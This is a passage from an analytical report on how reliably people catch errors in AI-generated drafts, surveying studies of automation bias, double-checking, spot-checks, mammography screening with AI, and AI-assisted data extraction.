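PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, a physician missed two thirds of them, a detection rate of about 0.33, which matches the illustrative rate for careless checks. One physician corrected all four drafts. Only five dealt with the most dangerous error, the ketoacidosis.

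Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians sent the erroneous drafts unedited. Since at least 65 percent missed each error, at least 20 percent must have edited each draft and left the error in it. The partner at the law firm did the same when he or she tidied the wording of a brief that still contained two false citations. A clinic or firm that counts edits as evidence of checking will overestimate how well its staff check.

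After the exercise, 90 percent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 percent considered the drafts safe to use, although all but one of the physicians had just sent at least one reply with an error in it. These ratings would make sense if people judge a tool by the errors they notice. Someone who caught one of the four errors would then have put the error rate at 1 in 18 instead of 4 in 18.

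Omissions are very hard to find in other settings. Fox and colleagues point out that AI judges do hardly better than chance on omissions, whereas Biro's physicians caught them about as often as factual errors. Omissions may be easier to catch in replies to patients because the replies are short and the patient's message describes the symptoms. A physician who reads "my child is very thirsty and keeps vomiting" can think of diabetes without help from the draft.

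The sample was small. If seven of 20 physicians catch an error, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 15 to 59 percent, which is too wide to tell a poor rate from a mediocre one. The study also had no comparison group of physicians who answered the same messages without a draft, and some of the 15 who missed the ketoacidosis might have missed it on their own. The results therefore measure how well physicians filter an AI's errors, which is what matters for checking, but not how many errors the AI caused.

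### Flawed diagnostic advice

People who know how AI systems fail might catch more of their errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

In one trial, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half received the recommendations as ChatGPT had produced them, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues,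 2025), sets out the marking scheme. Participants named up to three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps, with partial credit for partly correct answers.

Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians chose the right diagnosis in 90.5 percent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

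These averages understate the effect of each error because half the advice in the flawed group was sound. If this group did as well as the other on the three sound cases, its share of correct diagnoses on the three flawed ones must have been about 62 percent, some 29 points below the other group's. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of each group consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed advice affected only those who consulted it, it lowered their share of correct diagnoses on the flawed cases by about 41 points.

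Even so, these physicians seem to have resisted the errors better than Biro's did. One likely reason is that they had to make and defend a diagnosis, whereas Biro's physicians could just press "send". The training may also have helped, but everyone received it, so the trial can't show whether it did. The protocol of *Trust or Verify?* lists an enrolment of 50, but the results cover only 44 people, and in a trial this small the other six could shift the estimate. Members of the same group have since tested a nudge meant to make physicians more careful.

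#### Is it automation bias?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows an effect that wrong information from any source would have. A physician given a wrong opinion by a respected colleague would probably do worse too, and that would not be called automation bias. The protocol treats a larger gap between the groups' scores as a sign of stronger automation bias, but both groups received advice from the same AI system. The gap therefore measures the difference between good and bad advice, and part of it would appear even if the advice came from a textbook.

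To settle the question, researchers would need to give a third group the same flawed text and attribute it to a human specialist. If physicians chose the right diagnosis in 60 percent of cases when they believed the advice came from an AI system, and in 62 percent when they believed it came from a specialist, almost all the harm would be due to the bad advice itself. If the wrong advice attributed to a specialist left them right in 75 percent of cases, that would mean physicians believe bad advice much more readily when they think it comes from an AI system. Researchers would also have to vary the attribution of sound advice. Otherwise the result might only mean that physicians pay more attention to AI systems in general, which helps them when the advice is right.

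A fourth group should get no advice. Without it, the trial can't show whether physicians with the flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done alone. Other experiments suggest that bad AI advice often has this effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice made participants less accurate than they were without help. Dell'Acqua's consultants also got far fewer answers right with GPT-4 than without it on the task chosen to be too hard for the model. Neither result answers the objection, because neither study had a group that got the same bad advice from a person.

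The objection has little bearing on how many errors get through. The physicians had time, training and reference works, and bad advice still lowered their scores. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy. If people defer to machines in particular, a course on the weaknesses of AI makes sense. If any ready-made answer narrows their thinking, they will have the same trouble with a colleague's draft, and forming a view before they see the answer would help more.

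### Radiologists and the value of experience

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured what happens when wrong advice follows a run of good advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the design and results. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which expresses how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

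| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would conclude that a novice with AI is as good as a veteran. When the suggestion was wrong, veterans were more than twice as likely as novices to get the category right, but they still got it wrong more than half the time.

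The drop from about 80 to 20 percent combines the harm done by wrong suggestions with the help that novices got from correct ones. With no suggestion, they would presumably score somewhere in between. The lower figure may also understate detection, because a radiologist who rejects the suggested category but picks another wrong one counts as incorrect even though she noticed that something was off.

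*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes a baseline, because the same nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm (a bulge that can rupture). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the AI's false finding. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

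This is stronger evidence that AI findings can mislead people who would otherwise have been right. The inexperienced readers gave 12 fewer correct all-clears out of 30 than they had alone. But each experience group had only 30 readings, so the unchanged result for the very experienced readers is weak evidence that experience prevents this. The mammography study, which had three times as many readers, suggests that experienced readers can be misled too.

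Firms often have junior staff check AI drafts because their time costs less. If these results carry over to law and accounting, juniors are also the most likely to accept a wrong answer. A senior lawyer would cost more per hour but catch more errors, provided she looked at the items.

### Reviewers who had no AI

People also miss most planted errors in work done without AI. In a study published in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*, researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers on medical trials. They sent the papers to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or 29 to 33 percent.

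This estimate is far more precise than Biro's because each paper had hundreds of reviewers, and the two estimates are nearly the same. Reviewers missed about six in every nine major errors, even though their job is to find fault and they know that authors are fallible people who want to get published. This counts against blaming low detection rates on the fluency of language models or on misplaced trust in machines.

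Reviewers may be able to catch more errors than this count suggests. A reviewer who finds three fatal flaws has enough to recommend rejection and little reason to list six more. But a lawyer checking a brief needs to find every false citation, because she has to correct the brief.

Most peer reviewers read a paper and judge whether its methods and results make sense, rarely seeing the raw data. The experiments on Biro's physicians and the radiologists also tested people's judgment of an answer they were given. None of these studies measured how often someone misses a false citation after opening the cited case, so their results shouldn't serve as the detection rate for a full re-check. They apply better to the partner's reading of the brief than to the associate's 15 lookups, though her detection rate could fall towards these levels when a lookup requires judgment, such as deciding whether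 the brief subtly misdescribes a holding.

### When errors are rare

Planted errors usually make up a much larger share of the material than real errors would, because measuring a detection rate requires many errors. Estimating a rate of about a third to within ten percentage points takes roughly 85 observations of someone facing an error. If 1 percent of citations are false, getting that many would require 8,500 citations, or 142 briefs like the one in the example. Experimenters need much less material if they plant errors at a higher rate, such as four in 18 messages.

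| Experiment | Checkers | Frequency of errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Students with a monitor | 6 of 94 instructions | 35% |
| Biro and colleagues | Primary care physicians | 4 of 18 drafts | about 33% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists | 12 of 50 suggestions | 20 to 46% |
| BMJ reviewers | Peer reviewers | 9 major errors per paper | 29 to 33% |

Across these studies, the share of errors caught has no obvious relation to how frequent the errors were. But the tasks differ so much that one wouldn't expect to see a relation even if one existed. A proper test has to vary the frequency of errors while keeping the task the same.

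In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), an experiment modelled on baggage screening, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner varied how often targets appeared. Volunteers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered images. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to give up each search sooner, and they become more willing to decide that nothing is there.

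#### Why a sensible checker misses more rare errors

This can happen even when the checker isn't lazy. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well someone can tell good items from bad ones and how suspicious an item must look before she acts. Suppose each citation makes the associate suspicious to some degree. Her suspicion is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for correct citations and 2 for false ones, so the two distributions overlap. She looks into every citation for which her suspicion exceeds a threshold t.

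A low threshold wastes time on good citations, and a high one lets bad ones through. If a missed error costs 20 times as much as a needless query, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

t = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − q)/(20q)].

When 22 percent of items are wrong, as in Biro's experiment, the associate's threshold for querying a citation, t, is 0.13. She then catches 97 percent of the errors and queries 45 percent of the correct citations. When 1 percent are wrong, t rises to 1.80, and she queries only 4 percent of the correct citations but catches 58 percent of the errors. She is equally able to tell correct citations from wrong ones in both cases. She misses a larger share of the errors in the second because most suspicious-looking citations turn out to be correct, so querying them all is no longer worth the effort.

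The AI system makes 22 times fewer errors, but the share of all citations that are false and that she misses falls only from about 0.7 to 0.4 percent. Lijo's model gave a similar result for checking time. Here, much of the benefit of a better system is lost even though the time per item is fixed.

The model fits judgments better than database searches. Once an associate has typed a reference into a database, the threshold hardly matters. The rarity of errors has its effect earlier, by making her think she doesn't need to search at all.

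#### Can a better AI system lead to worse work?

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the candidates less accurately than those with the worse one, who put in more effort and were less inclined to accept its recommendations automatically.

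How far this can happen depends on what share of errors the checkers caught before. If they caught a third, two thirds already escaped, so even if they stop checking altogether, the number that escape can rise only by half. A new system that makes at least a third fewer errors will then leave no more of them in the finished work, however complacent people become. If the checkers caught 90 percent, stopping would multiply the escaped errors by ten, and the new system would need to make 90 percent fewer errors just to compensate. Complacency is therefore more dangerous in firms that check well than in a clinic whose doctors perform like Biro's.

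Recruitment also differs from most of the work discussed here because a recruiter who doubts a recommendation has no source that would prove it wrong. Her own effort is therefore the main safeguard. In work where a quick lookup can show whether an output is correct, a firm could prevent much of the decline by making the lookup compulsory.

#### How far the measured rates apply to ordinary work

If people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, experiments with frequent planted errors overstate how many real ones they catch. Biro's physicians saw an error in one of every four or five drafts, and in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the group given flawed outputs saw one in every second case. According to Medical Economics, Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Vigilance would presumably decline further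 if only one draft in a hundred were bad, but the study didn't vary the frequency of errors, so it can't confirm this.

The overstatement will be small where real errors are common. Fox and colleagues found a verified failure in nearly a third of AI scribe notes, so 4 in 18 is a plausible rate for notes with some error. That rate is far too high for a missed emergency in a child, and for false citations in an AI-drafted brief if the rates that Liu and colleagues measured are typical. The most harmful errors are often the rarest, and the experiments probably overstate how often checkers catch them.

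Other features of an experiment lower the measured catch rate. A wrong reply in a simulation can't harm a real child, and the physician has never met the patient and can't phone the parents. In practice, fear of a complaint or lawsuit might make her read more carefully, though a full inbox at the end of a long day works against that. Nobody has measured the net effect of these influences for AI-drafted messages in live clinics.

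Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones a system makes, and studies of errors that nobody planted have found both high and low detection rates. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians seem to have caught most of the errors, but they accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent of the cases led to unnecessary drugs. They had the trace to read, and a trained clinician can compare it with the label quickly. Peer reviewers did much worse when they had to notice what authors had left out, identifying only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real randomized trials, according to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*.

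A law firm can't assume that any of these detection rates applies to its own checks. A third is a reasonable starting guess for someone who reads an AI draft and judges whether it looks right, but it is probably too low for someone who looks up each citation, at least when the cited case doesn't exist. The firm could get a better figure by planting a few false citations in drafts that its associates are about to check, then removing any they miss before the brief leaves the firm.

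## Studies that compare one checking procedure with another

In a direct test of spot-checks, researchers would give the same AI drafts to a large group of professionals. Half of the group, chosen at random, would check a quarter of the items, and the rest would check every item. The researchers would then count the remaining errors. Hospitals, research teams and screening programs have compared other procedures, such as one checker against two, or a second checker who has seen the first checker's answer against one who hasn't. Many of these studies don't involve AI, but they show what an organization gains by adding a check and loses by dropping one.

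### Double-checks of medicines

If one checker misses a third of the errors, adding a second checker is the obvious remedy. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient gets it, especially if the patient is a child or the drug is dangerous.

In 2016, trained observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. For 3,563 of these, hospital policy required an independent double-check, in which the second nurse verifies the order, the calculation and the drug without hearing any details from the first. The nurses nearly always called a colleague over, but only 36 doses (1 percent) got an independent check. For 92.5 percent, the second nurse made a primed check; for example, the first nurse had already named the drug. The remaining doses had an incomplete check or none.

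A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose compared the observers' records with the patients' charts. There were 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the others. These rates are so high because the study counted every departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After statistical adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.89 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so a moderate benefit is still possible, but it would have to justify about 107 hours of the second nurses' time per thousand doses.

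Checks that nurses chose to make had better results. Another 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk medicines such as creams and vitamins, needed no second check by policy, but nurses requested one 416 times. The doses they had checked had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest, and the difference remained after adjustment. Perhaps the nurses targeted their checks by asking for help when they felt unsure. They may also have been more careful in other ways, and an observational study can't fully separate these explanations.

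The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found 13 studies and judged three to be of good quality. One of the three linked double-checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The review concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

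There are few randomized trials. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) cites a classic trial in which double-checks lowered the error rate from 2.98 to 2.12 per thousand medicines. Its researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) used a simulation with planted errors. Seven of the 21 pairs of nurses who double-checked noticed a dosing error, compared with two of the 22 pairs told to single-check. In some double-checking pairs, the first nurse voiced a doubt and the second wrongly reassured her.

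Stronger effects have appeared in hospital records, but they are hard to interpret. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* (Machado, Henrique and colleagues, 2024) examined 452 prescriptions at a hospital in Rio de Janeiro. Doses were missing for 11 of the 260 prescriptions that nurses had double-checked (4 percent) and 27 of the 192 others (14 percent). The omission rate was therefore 70 percent lower for double-checked prescriptions (a ratio of 0.30), although the paper describes this as a 30 percent reduction. But the researchers counted a dose as omitted when nobody had ticked it off on the prescription, and a prescription as double-checked when a nurse had stamped it. A nurse too busy for paperwork would leave out both marks, even if she had checked the drug and given the dose.

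#### What independence adds

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* reports a 2026 randomized trial that did enforce independence. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 two-hour simulations, preparing medicines with planted errors. Each pair used single checks for some sets and independent double-checks for others, in random order. Across 640 opportunities to catch an error, the nurses caught 66.3 percent with single checks and 77.7 percent with independent double-checks.

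If the two nurses' misses were independent, a pair should miss only about 11 percent (0.337 × 0.337). The table shows the same calculation by experience level, which is only a rough benchmark because the nurses in a pair may have differed in experience.

| Nurses | Caught by one nurse | Expected from two with independent misses | Caught by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 89% | 78% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73% | 93% | 67% |
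| More experienced | 63% | 86% | 83% |

Experienced nurses came close to the benchmark, but early-career nurses did no better with a double-check than alone. The difference between 73 and 67 percent could easily be chance, but a second check clearly didn't add the calculated 20 percentage points.

One explanation is social loafing, a loss of individual effort when people work in groups. The researchers tested for it by comparing how many errors a nurse caught alone with how many she caught as the first of two checkers, when the task was the same but she knew someone would check after her. Early-career nurses caught 26 percent more errors alone. This implies that they caught roughly 58 percent as first checkers, so the second checker was largely catching errors that the first would have caught if she had been working alone.

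The independent double-check also took about five minutes longer per set of medicines. The researchers concluded that it may be unsuitable as a universal policy and that hospitals might gain more by improving single checks. Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (2026) describes a British study of whether hospitals can feasibly drop unnecessary double-checks.

A law firm should be careful about applying either conclusion, because the nurses had to find wrong drugs and doses during a busy simulated shift, and an associate checking a list of citations may work quite differently. But the firm in the hypothetical example already relied on something close to the primed checks in Sydney, since the partner read a draft that an associate had just corrected. He had reason to think the citations were fine, and the associate could expect him to catch whatever she missed.

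### Less effort behind another checker

In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, a Hospital + Healthcare commentary on double-checks, the trial's researchers note that studies have found social loafing in groups from aviation to rescue work. Social loafing can also happen when the other checker is a machine.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 people to look for defects in images of circuit boards. The images were blurred until the participant moved the mouse over them, so the researchers could record which parts each person inspected. Half worked alone. The other half inspected boards after a robot and could see which defects it had marked. The robot was reliable at first but later missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five, and those working after the robot found 3.3.

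The two groups spent about the same time on the task and inspected about the same amount of each board. The people who checked after the robot also didn't report less effort. They seem to have looked at the defects without taking them in, as Parasuraman and Manzey described for people who monitor gauges. A firm that recorded whether its associates opened each case, and for how long, might not be able to tell an attentive check from an inattentive one.

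The robot's presence lowered the person's detection rate, d, from about 0.85 to 0.66. The combination was still worthwhile if the robot caught most defects, because the person had to deal only with the few it missed. But an organization will overestimate its safety if it relies on detection rates from people who work alone. If an AI system catches 80 percent of the errors in a draft, and a lawyer who works alone catches 85 percent, one would expect both to miss 3 percent of the errors. If her detection rate falls to 66 percent when she checks after the AI, both miss 6.8 percent, more than twice as many. This example is hypothetical except for the lawyer's two detection rates, which come from laboratory volunteers with nothing at stake.

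Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 274 oncology nurses in Switzerland, who overwhelmingly believed in double-checks. About 30 percent agreed that some colleagues rely too much on the second person, but only 15 percent said they sometimes do so themselves. Nearly half said that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a double-check. Even so, 83 percent were confident that they detect every important inconsistency, which is hard to reconcile with the detection rates in the simulations.

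Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped second checks when colleagues kept interrupting them, when nobody was free to help, or when the risk seemed low. Some consciously decided that a medicine didn't need a second check. Their hospitals' policy was a full re-check by two people, but in practice the nurses spot-checked items they chose themselves.

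### Checking every drug or only the dangerous ones

If nurses are going to skip some checks anyway, a hospital could decide in advance which ones matter most. *Medical error in neonatal units* (Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 117 Italian units for newborns, of which 89 answered. In some units a second nurse checked the preparation of every drug, while others required a check only for high-alert drugs, such as insulin and heparin, with which a mistake is more likely to cause serious harm.

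| Second check of drug preparation | Units | Units reporting five or more errors a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every drug | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Only high-alert drugs | 35 | 24 (69%) |
| None | 24 | 9 (38%) |

Units that checked only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors, compared with units that checked everything (95 percent confidence interval 2.11 to 18.6). But units with no second check reported far fewer errors than units that checked only high-alert drugs. If less checking let more errors through, the units with no second check should have reported the most, so the result doesn't prove that partial checking lets more errors through.

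At one point, Massenzi and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite, that checks limited to high-alert drugs were better at detecting errors. On this reading, a unit that reports more errors is finding more of them. It isn't obvious why nurses who check fewer drugs should find more errors, unless checking everything makes them inattentive. A few paragraphs later, Massenzi and colleagues take the same data as support for more thorough checks. The two readings can't both be right, and the survey gives little reason to choose between them.

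The number of errors a unit reports probably depends mostly on how willing and able its staff are to report them. Units in northern Italy had 14.5 times the odds of reporting five or more errors compared with units in the south and the islands. The odds were also higher in units with electronic reporting (4.75 times) or anonymous reporting (3.11 times). The analysis tested each factor separately, so it can't show whether the high-alert policy matters after accounting for region and reporting system. Staff estimated the 2020 counts between 2022 and 2023, and most units had no annual error report to consult.

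The same problem would arise if a law firm compared its offices by the number of AI errors they logged. An office that checks carefully and admits its mistakes could look worse than one that does neither. Judging a checking policy requires counting the errors that nobody caught, which takes either planted errors or an outcome that later reveals the misses.

### Fewer human readings of mammograms

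Breast cancer screening has such an outcome in interval cancers, which are cancers found between two screening rounds. A tumor that radiologists miss often causes symptoms before the next appointment. Some interval cancers grew after the mammogram and were not visible on it, but the rest are escaped errors in the sense used here.

In many European programs, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether one radiologist would often be enough. Between 2021 and 2022, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to the usual double reading or to a procedure in which an AI system scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

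The AI procedure reduced the number of human readings by 44 percent. Radiologists also found more cancers with it, 6.4 per thousand women compared with 5.0 under double reading. The higher detection rate alone doesn't prove that the AI procedure was better, since some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues published the more important result, the rate of interval cancers, in *The Lancet* in 2026. It was 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group (82 cases) and 1.76 in the double-reading group (93 cases).

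The difference of 11 cases could be due to chance. But the trial was designed to show that the AI procedure wasn't much worse, and the researchers had agreed in advance to accept up to 20 percent more interval cancers. The confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so an increase of more than 18 percent is unlikely. The share of cancers that screening detected rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, and the share of healthy women correctly given the all-clear was 98.5 percent in both groups.

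This trial is much stronger evidence that an organization can safely cut human checking than the medicine studies are. It was randomized, took place in ordinary screening, and was large enough to measure a rare outcome. Finding the misses also did not depend on radiologists being willing to report their own.

However, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial is not evidence for spot-checks. Only the second human reading became selective. If the AI counts as a reader, most women still had two readings and those at highest risk had three. For the hypothetical brief, the equivalent would be a lawyer who opens all 60 cases with an AI system's warnings beside her, and a second lawyer who opens the riskiest ones again. Nobody in the trial tried the associate's method of looking up 15 citations and trusting the rest.

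Several conditions probably made the result possible. The risk score came from a system trained on many mammograms with known outcomes, so a low score meant a low risk. A firm that wants to rank citations by risk would have to test its score against known errors in the same way. The AI also examined the image itself rather than a radiologist's report, so it could find a tumor that the radiologist had overlooked. It presumably shared fewer of the radiologist's misses than a second radiologist would have. As the arithmetic of shared blind spots shows, a checker with different blind spots can catch more of the remaining errors than a more skilled checker with similar ones.

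A system that reviews its own draft of a legal brief has no such advantage. The trial also tested a single AI product in one country, with radiologists who routinely read mammograms and knew the procedure was being studied. The detection rate could fall if radiologists came to rely on low scores over several years.

### AI drafts of research data

Medical researchers do a kind of checking that is closer to a lawyer's or an auditor's. For a systematic review, which pools the results of many studies, they copy numbers and descriptions from each paper into a table, a step called data extraction. Every entry has a source, so researchers can compare checking procedures by the share of entries that end up wrong.

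Before AI systems could do such work, Buscemi and colleagues (2006) compared two common procedures in *Single data extraction generated more errors than double data extraction in systematic reviews*. In one, a primed check of every item, a researcher filled in the table and a second verified it. In the other, an independent redo, two researchers filled in separate tables and then compared them. The primed check left about 22 percent more errors but took 36 percent less time. For most outcomes, the additional errors made no substantial difference to the pooled results.

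Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model*, compared two ways of extracting and checking data in six ongoing systematic reviews. One team used the traditional procedure, in which one person extracts the data and another verifies it. In the other team, versions of Claude extracted the data and a person verified it. Judges who didn't know which team had produced an entry decided which entries were wrong.

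The preprint *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* reports that the teams extracted 9,341 items from 63 studies and agreed on 77.2 percent of them. In the published results, 9 percent of entries were wrong with AI and 11 percent without it. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5 and 2.7 percent. The AI procedure saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that classifying errors took subjective judgment and that they had trouble tracking time consistently.

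After a person had verified the AI's entries with the paper at hand, about 9 percent were still wrong. For anyone who checks AI drafts, that may matter more than the comparison with 11 percent. Most of the errors were missing data, which item-by-item checks tend to overlook. The study had no third group in which nobody verified the AI's work, so it can't show how many errors the verification removed.

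#### What the human check removed

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*, do include an AI-only condition. They built a tool on GPT-4o that extracts details such as lens type, eye pressure and any complications from eye surgery records, and tested it on 5,834 documents from 91 patients. In a second condition, a clinician extracted the data by hand, and in a third, a clinician reviewed the tool's answers with the relevant passages beside them. Three clinical reviewers agreed on the correct answers.

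| Procedure | Accuracy | Time per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 82.3% | 25.2 minutes |
| AI alone | 94.3% | 80 seconds |
| AI, then clinician | 97.1% | 8.8 minutes |

The clinician alone did worst, especially on complications. The clinician tended to miss faint signs, such as a note of "trace" inflammation, and to lose track when a patient had made many visits. On this task, requiring people to do the work themselves would have tripled the error rate compared with using the AI alone.

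Human review cut the AI's error rate from 5.8 to 2.9 percent, removing about half of the errors (c·d was about 0.5 in the earlier formula). Again, the checkers did worse on items that needed judgment. Review removed about 69 percent of the errors in basic surgical details, 50 percent of those in eye measurements and 40 percent of those in complications, although each of these figures rests on a few dozen errors at most.

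On these figures, the tool made 0.92 errors in each patient's 16 items, and the review removed 0.45 of them. The review took 8.8 minutes per patient, so the clinician spent roughly 20 minutes for each error removed. By Deming's reasoning, the review is worth doing if a missed error does more harm than the loss of that time. This is likely when the data guide a patient's treatment, but less certain for a table of lens types. Reviewing only the complications might be a better use of the time.

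Accuracy may be lower elsewhere, because the team trained its own tool on one hospital's notes and tested it on that hospital's patients. The human-only figure depends on how careful one clinician was over 38 hours of tedious work. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) likewise found, in a small pilot of another tool, that experts extracted data 23.5 percent more accurately and in 63.4 percent less time with AI than without it.

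#### Comparing two independent extractions

An independent redo also takes much less human time when an AI system produces one of the two versions. Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, tried this on a review of five studies. ChatGPT and a human reviewer each filled in the same 120 items without seeing the other's answers, and the team went back to the papers to settle every disagreement.

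The two versions agreed on 99 of the 120 items. They agreed on every item about the design of the studies but on only 18 of 30 about their content, such as outcomes and key findings. The researchers attributed 13 of the 21 disagreements to misclassifications by the AI and two to invented details. To save time, a team could check only those 21 items against the papers, a spot-check of 17.5 percent of the table that would be much better targeted than a random one.

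Comparing a person's extraction with the AI's would miss any mistake that both made. Sanchez-Piedra and colleagues treated the human reviewers as the reference, so their results can't show how often this happened. The procedure also takes longer than reviewing an AI draft, because the person has to do the whole extraction.

### Answering before or after the AI

The people who reviewed AI drafts in these studies saw the AI's answers first. Reviewers could instead write down their own answers before seeing the AI's.

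*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two procedures with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, while others had to record a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. They didn't take longer to complete the task.

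Whether such resistance helps depends on who is usually right when the person and the AI disagree. If the AI is right in a share r of the disagreements, a person who always keeps her own answer is right in at most 1 − r of them, so she does better than someone who always defers only if r is below one half. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the AI was right in 78 percent of its disagreements with the first human review about a complication, so a clinician who always kept her own answer would have been right in at most 22 percent of them. By contrast, the physicians who received deliberately flawed diagnoses would have done better to trust their own judgment.

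A professional who doesn't know r can do better than either rule by opening the source whenever her answer differs from the AI's. Her first answer is then useful even if it is often wrong, because comparing it with the AI's shows her where to look. In Fogliato's study, however, when radiologists who had answered first disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion than those who had seen its findings from the start. Committing to an answer seems to have made them surer of it. A firm that asks its lawyers to answer first would therefore also have to require them to go back to the source whenever the AI's answer differs.

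## Experiments on making people check more carefully

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's output changes the order of their work. Most other attempts to improve checking instead add something to the output, such as a warning, a highlight or a link to a source. Some of these experiments tested physicians or researchers on work like their own, while others tested paid online participants, who usually know less about the subject and have less at stake.

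### Traffic lights for diagnostic advice

The group that gave physicians flawed diagnostic advice has since tested a way to protect physicians from such advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases to diagnose. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. All participants had been trained to use AI, for at least ten hours according to the registry entry of the same name at ClinicalTrials.Veeva.

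The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw two cues whenever they opened the panel with ChatGPT's advice. The first, at the top, was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a numerical rating and a colored light for each recommendation. Three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the color. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above this but below 100 percent, and green if all three models were fully confident. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90 percent, a recommendation rated 85 would get a red light and one rated 95 an orange light.

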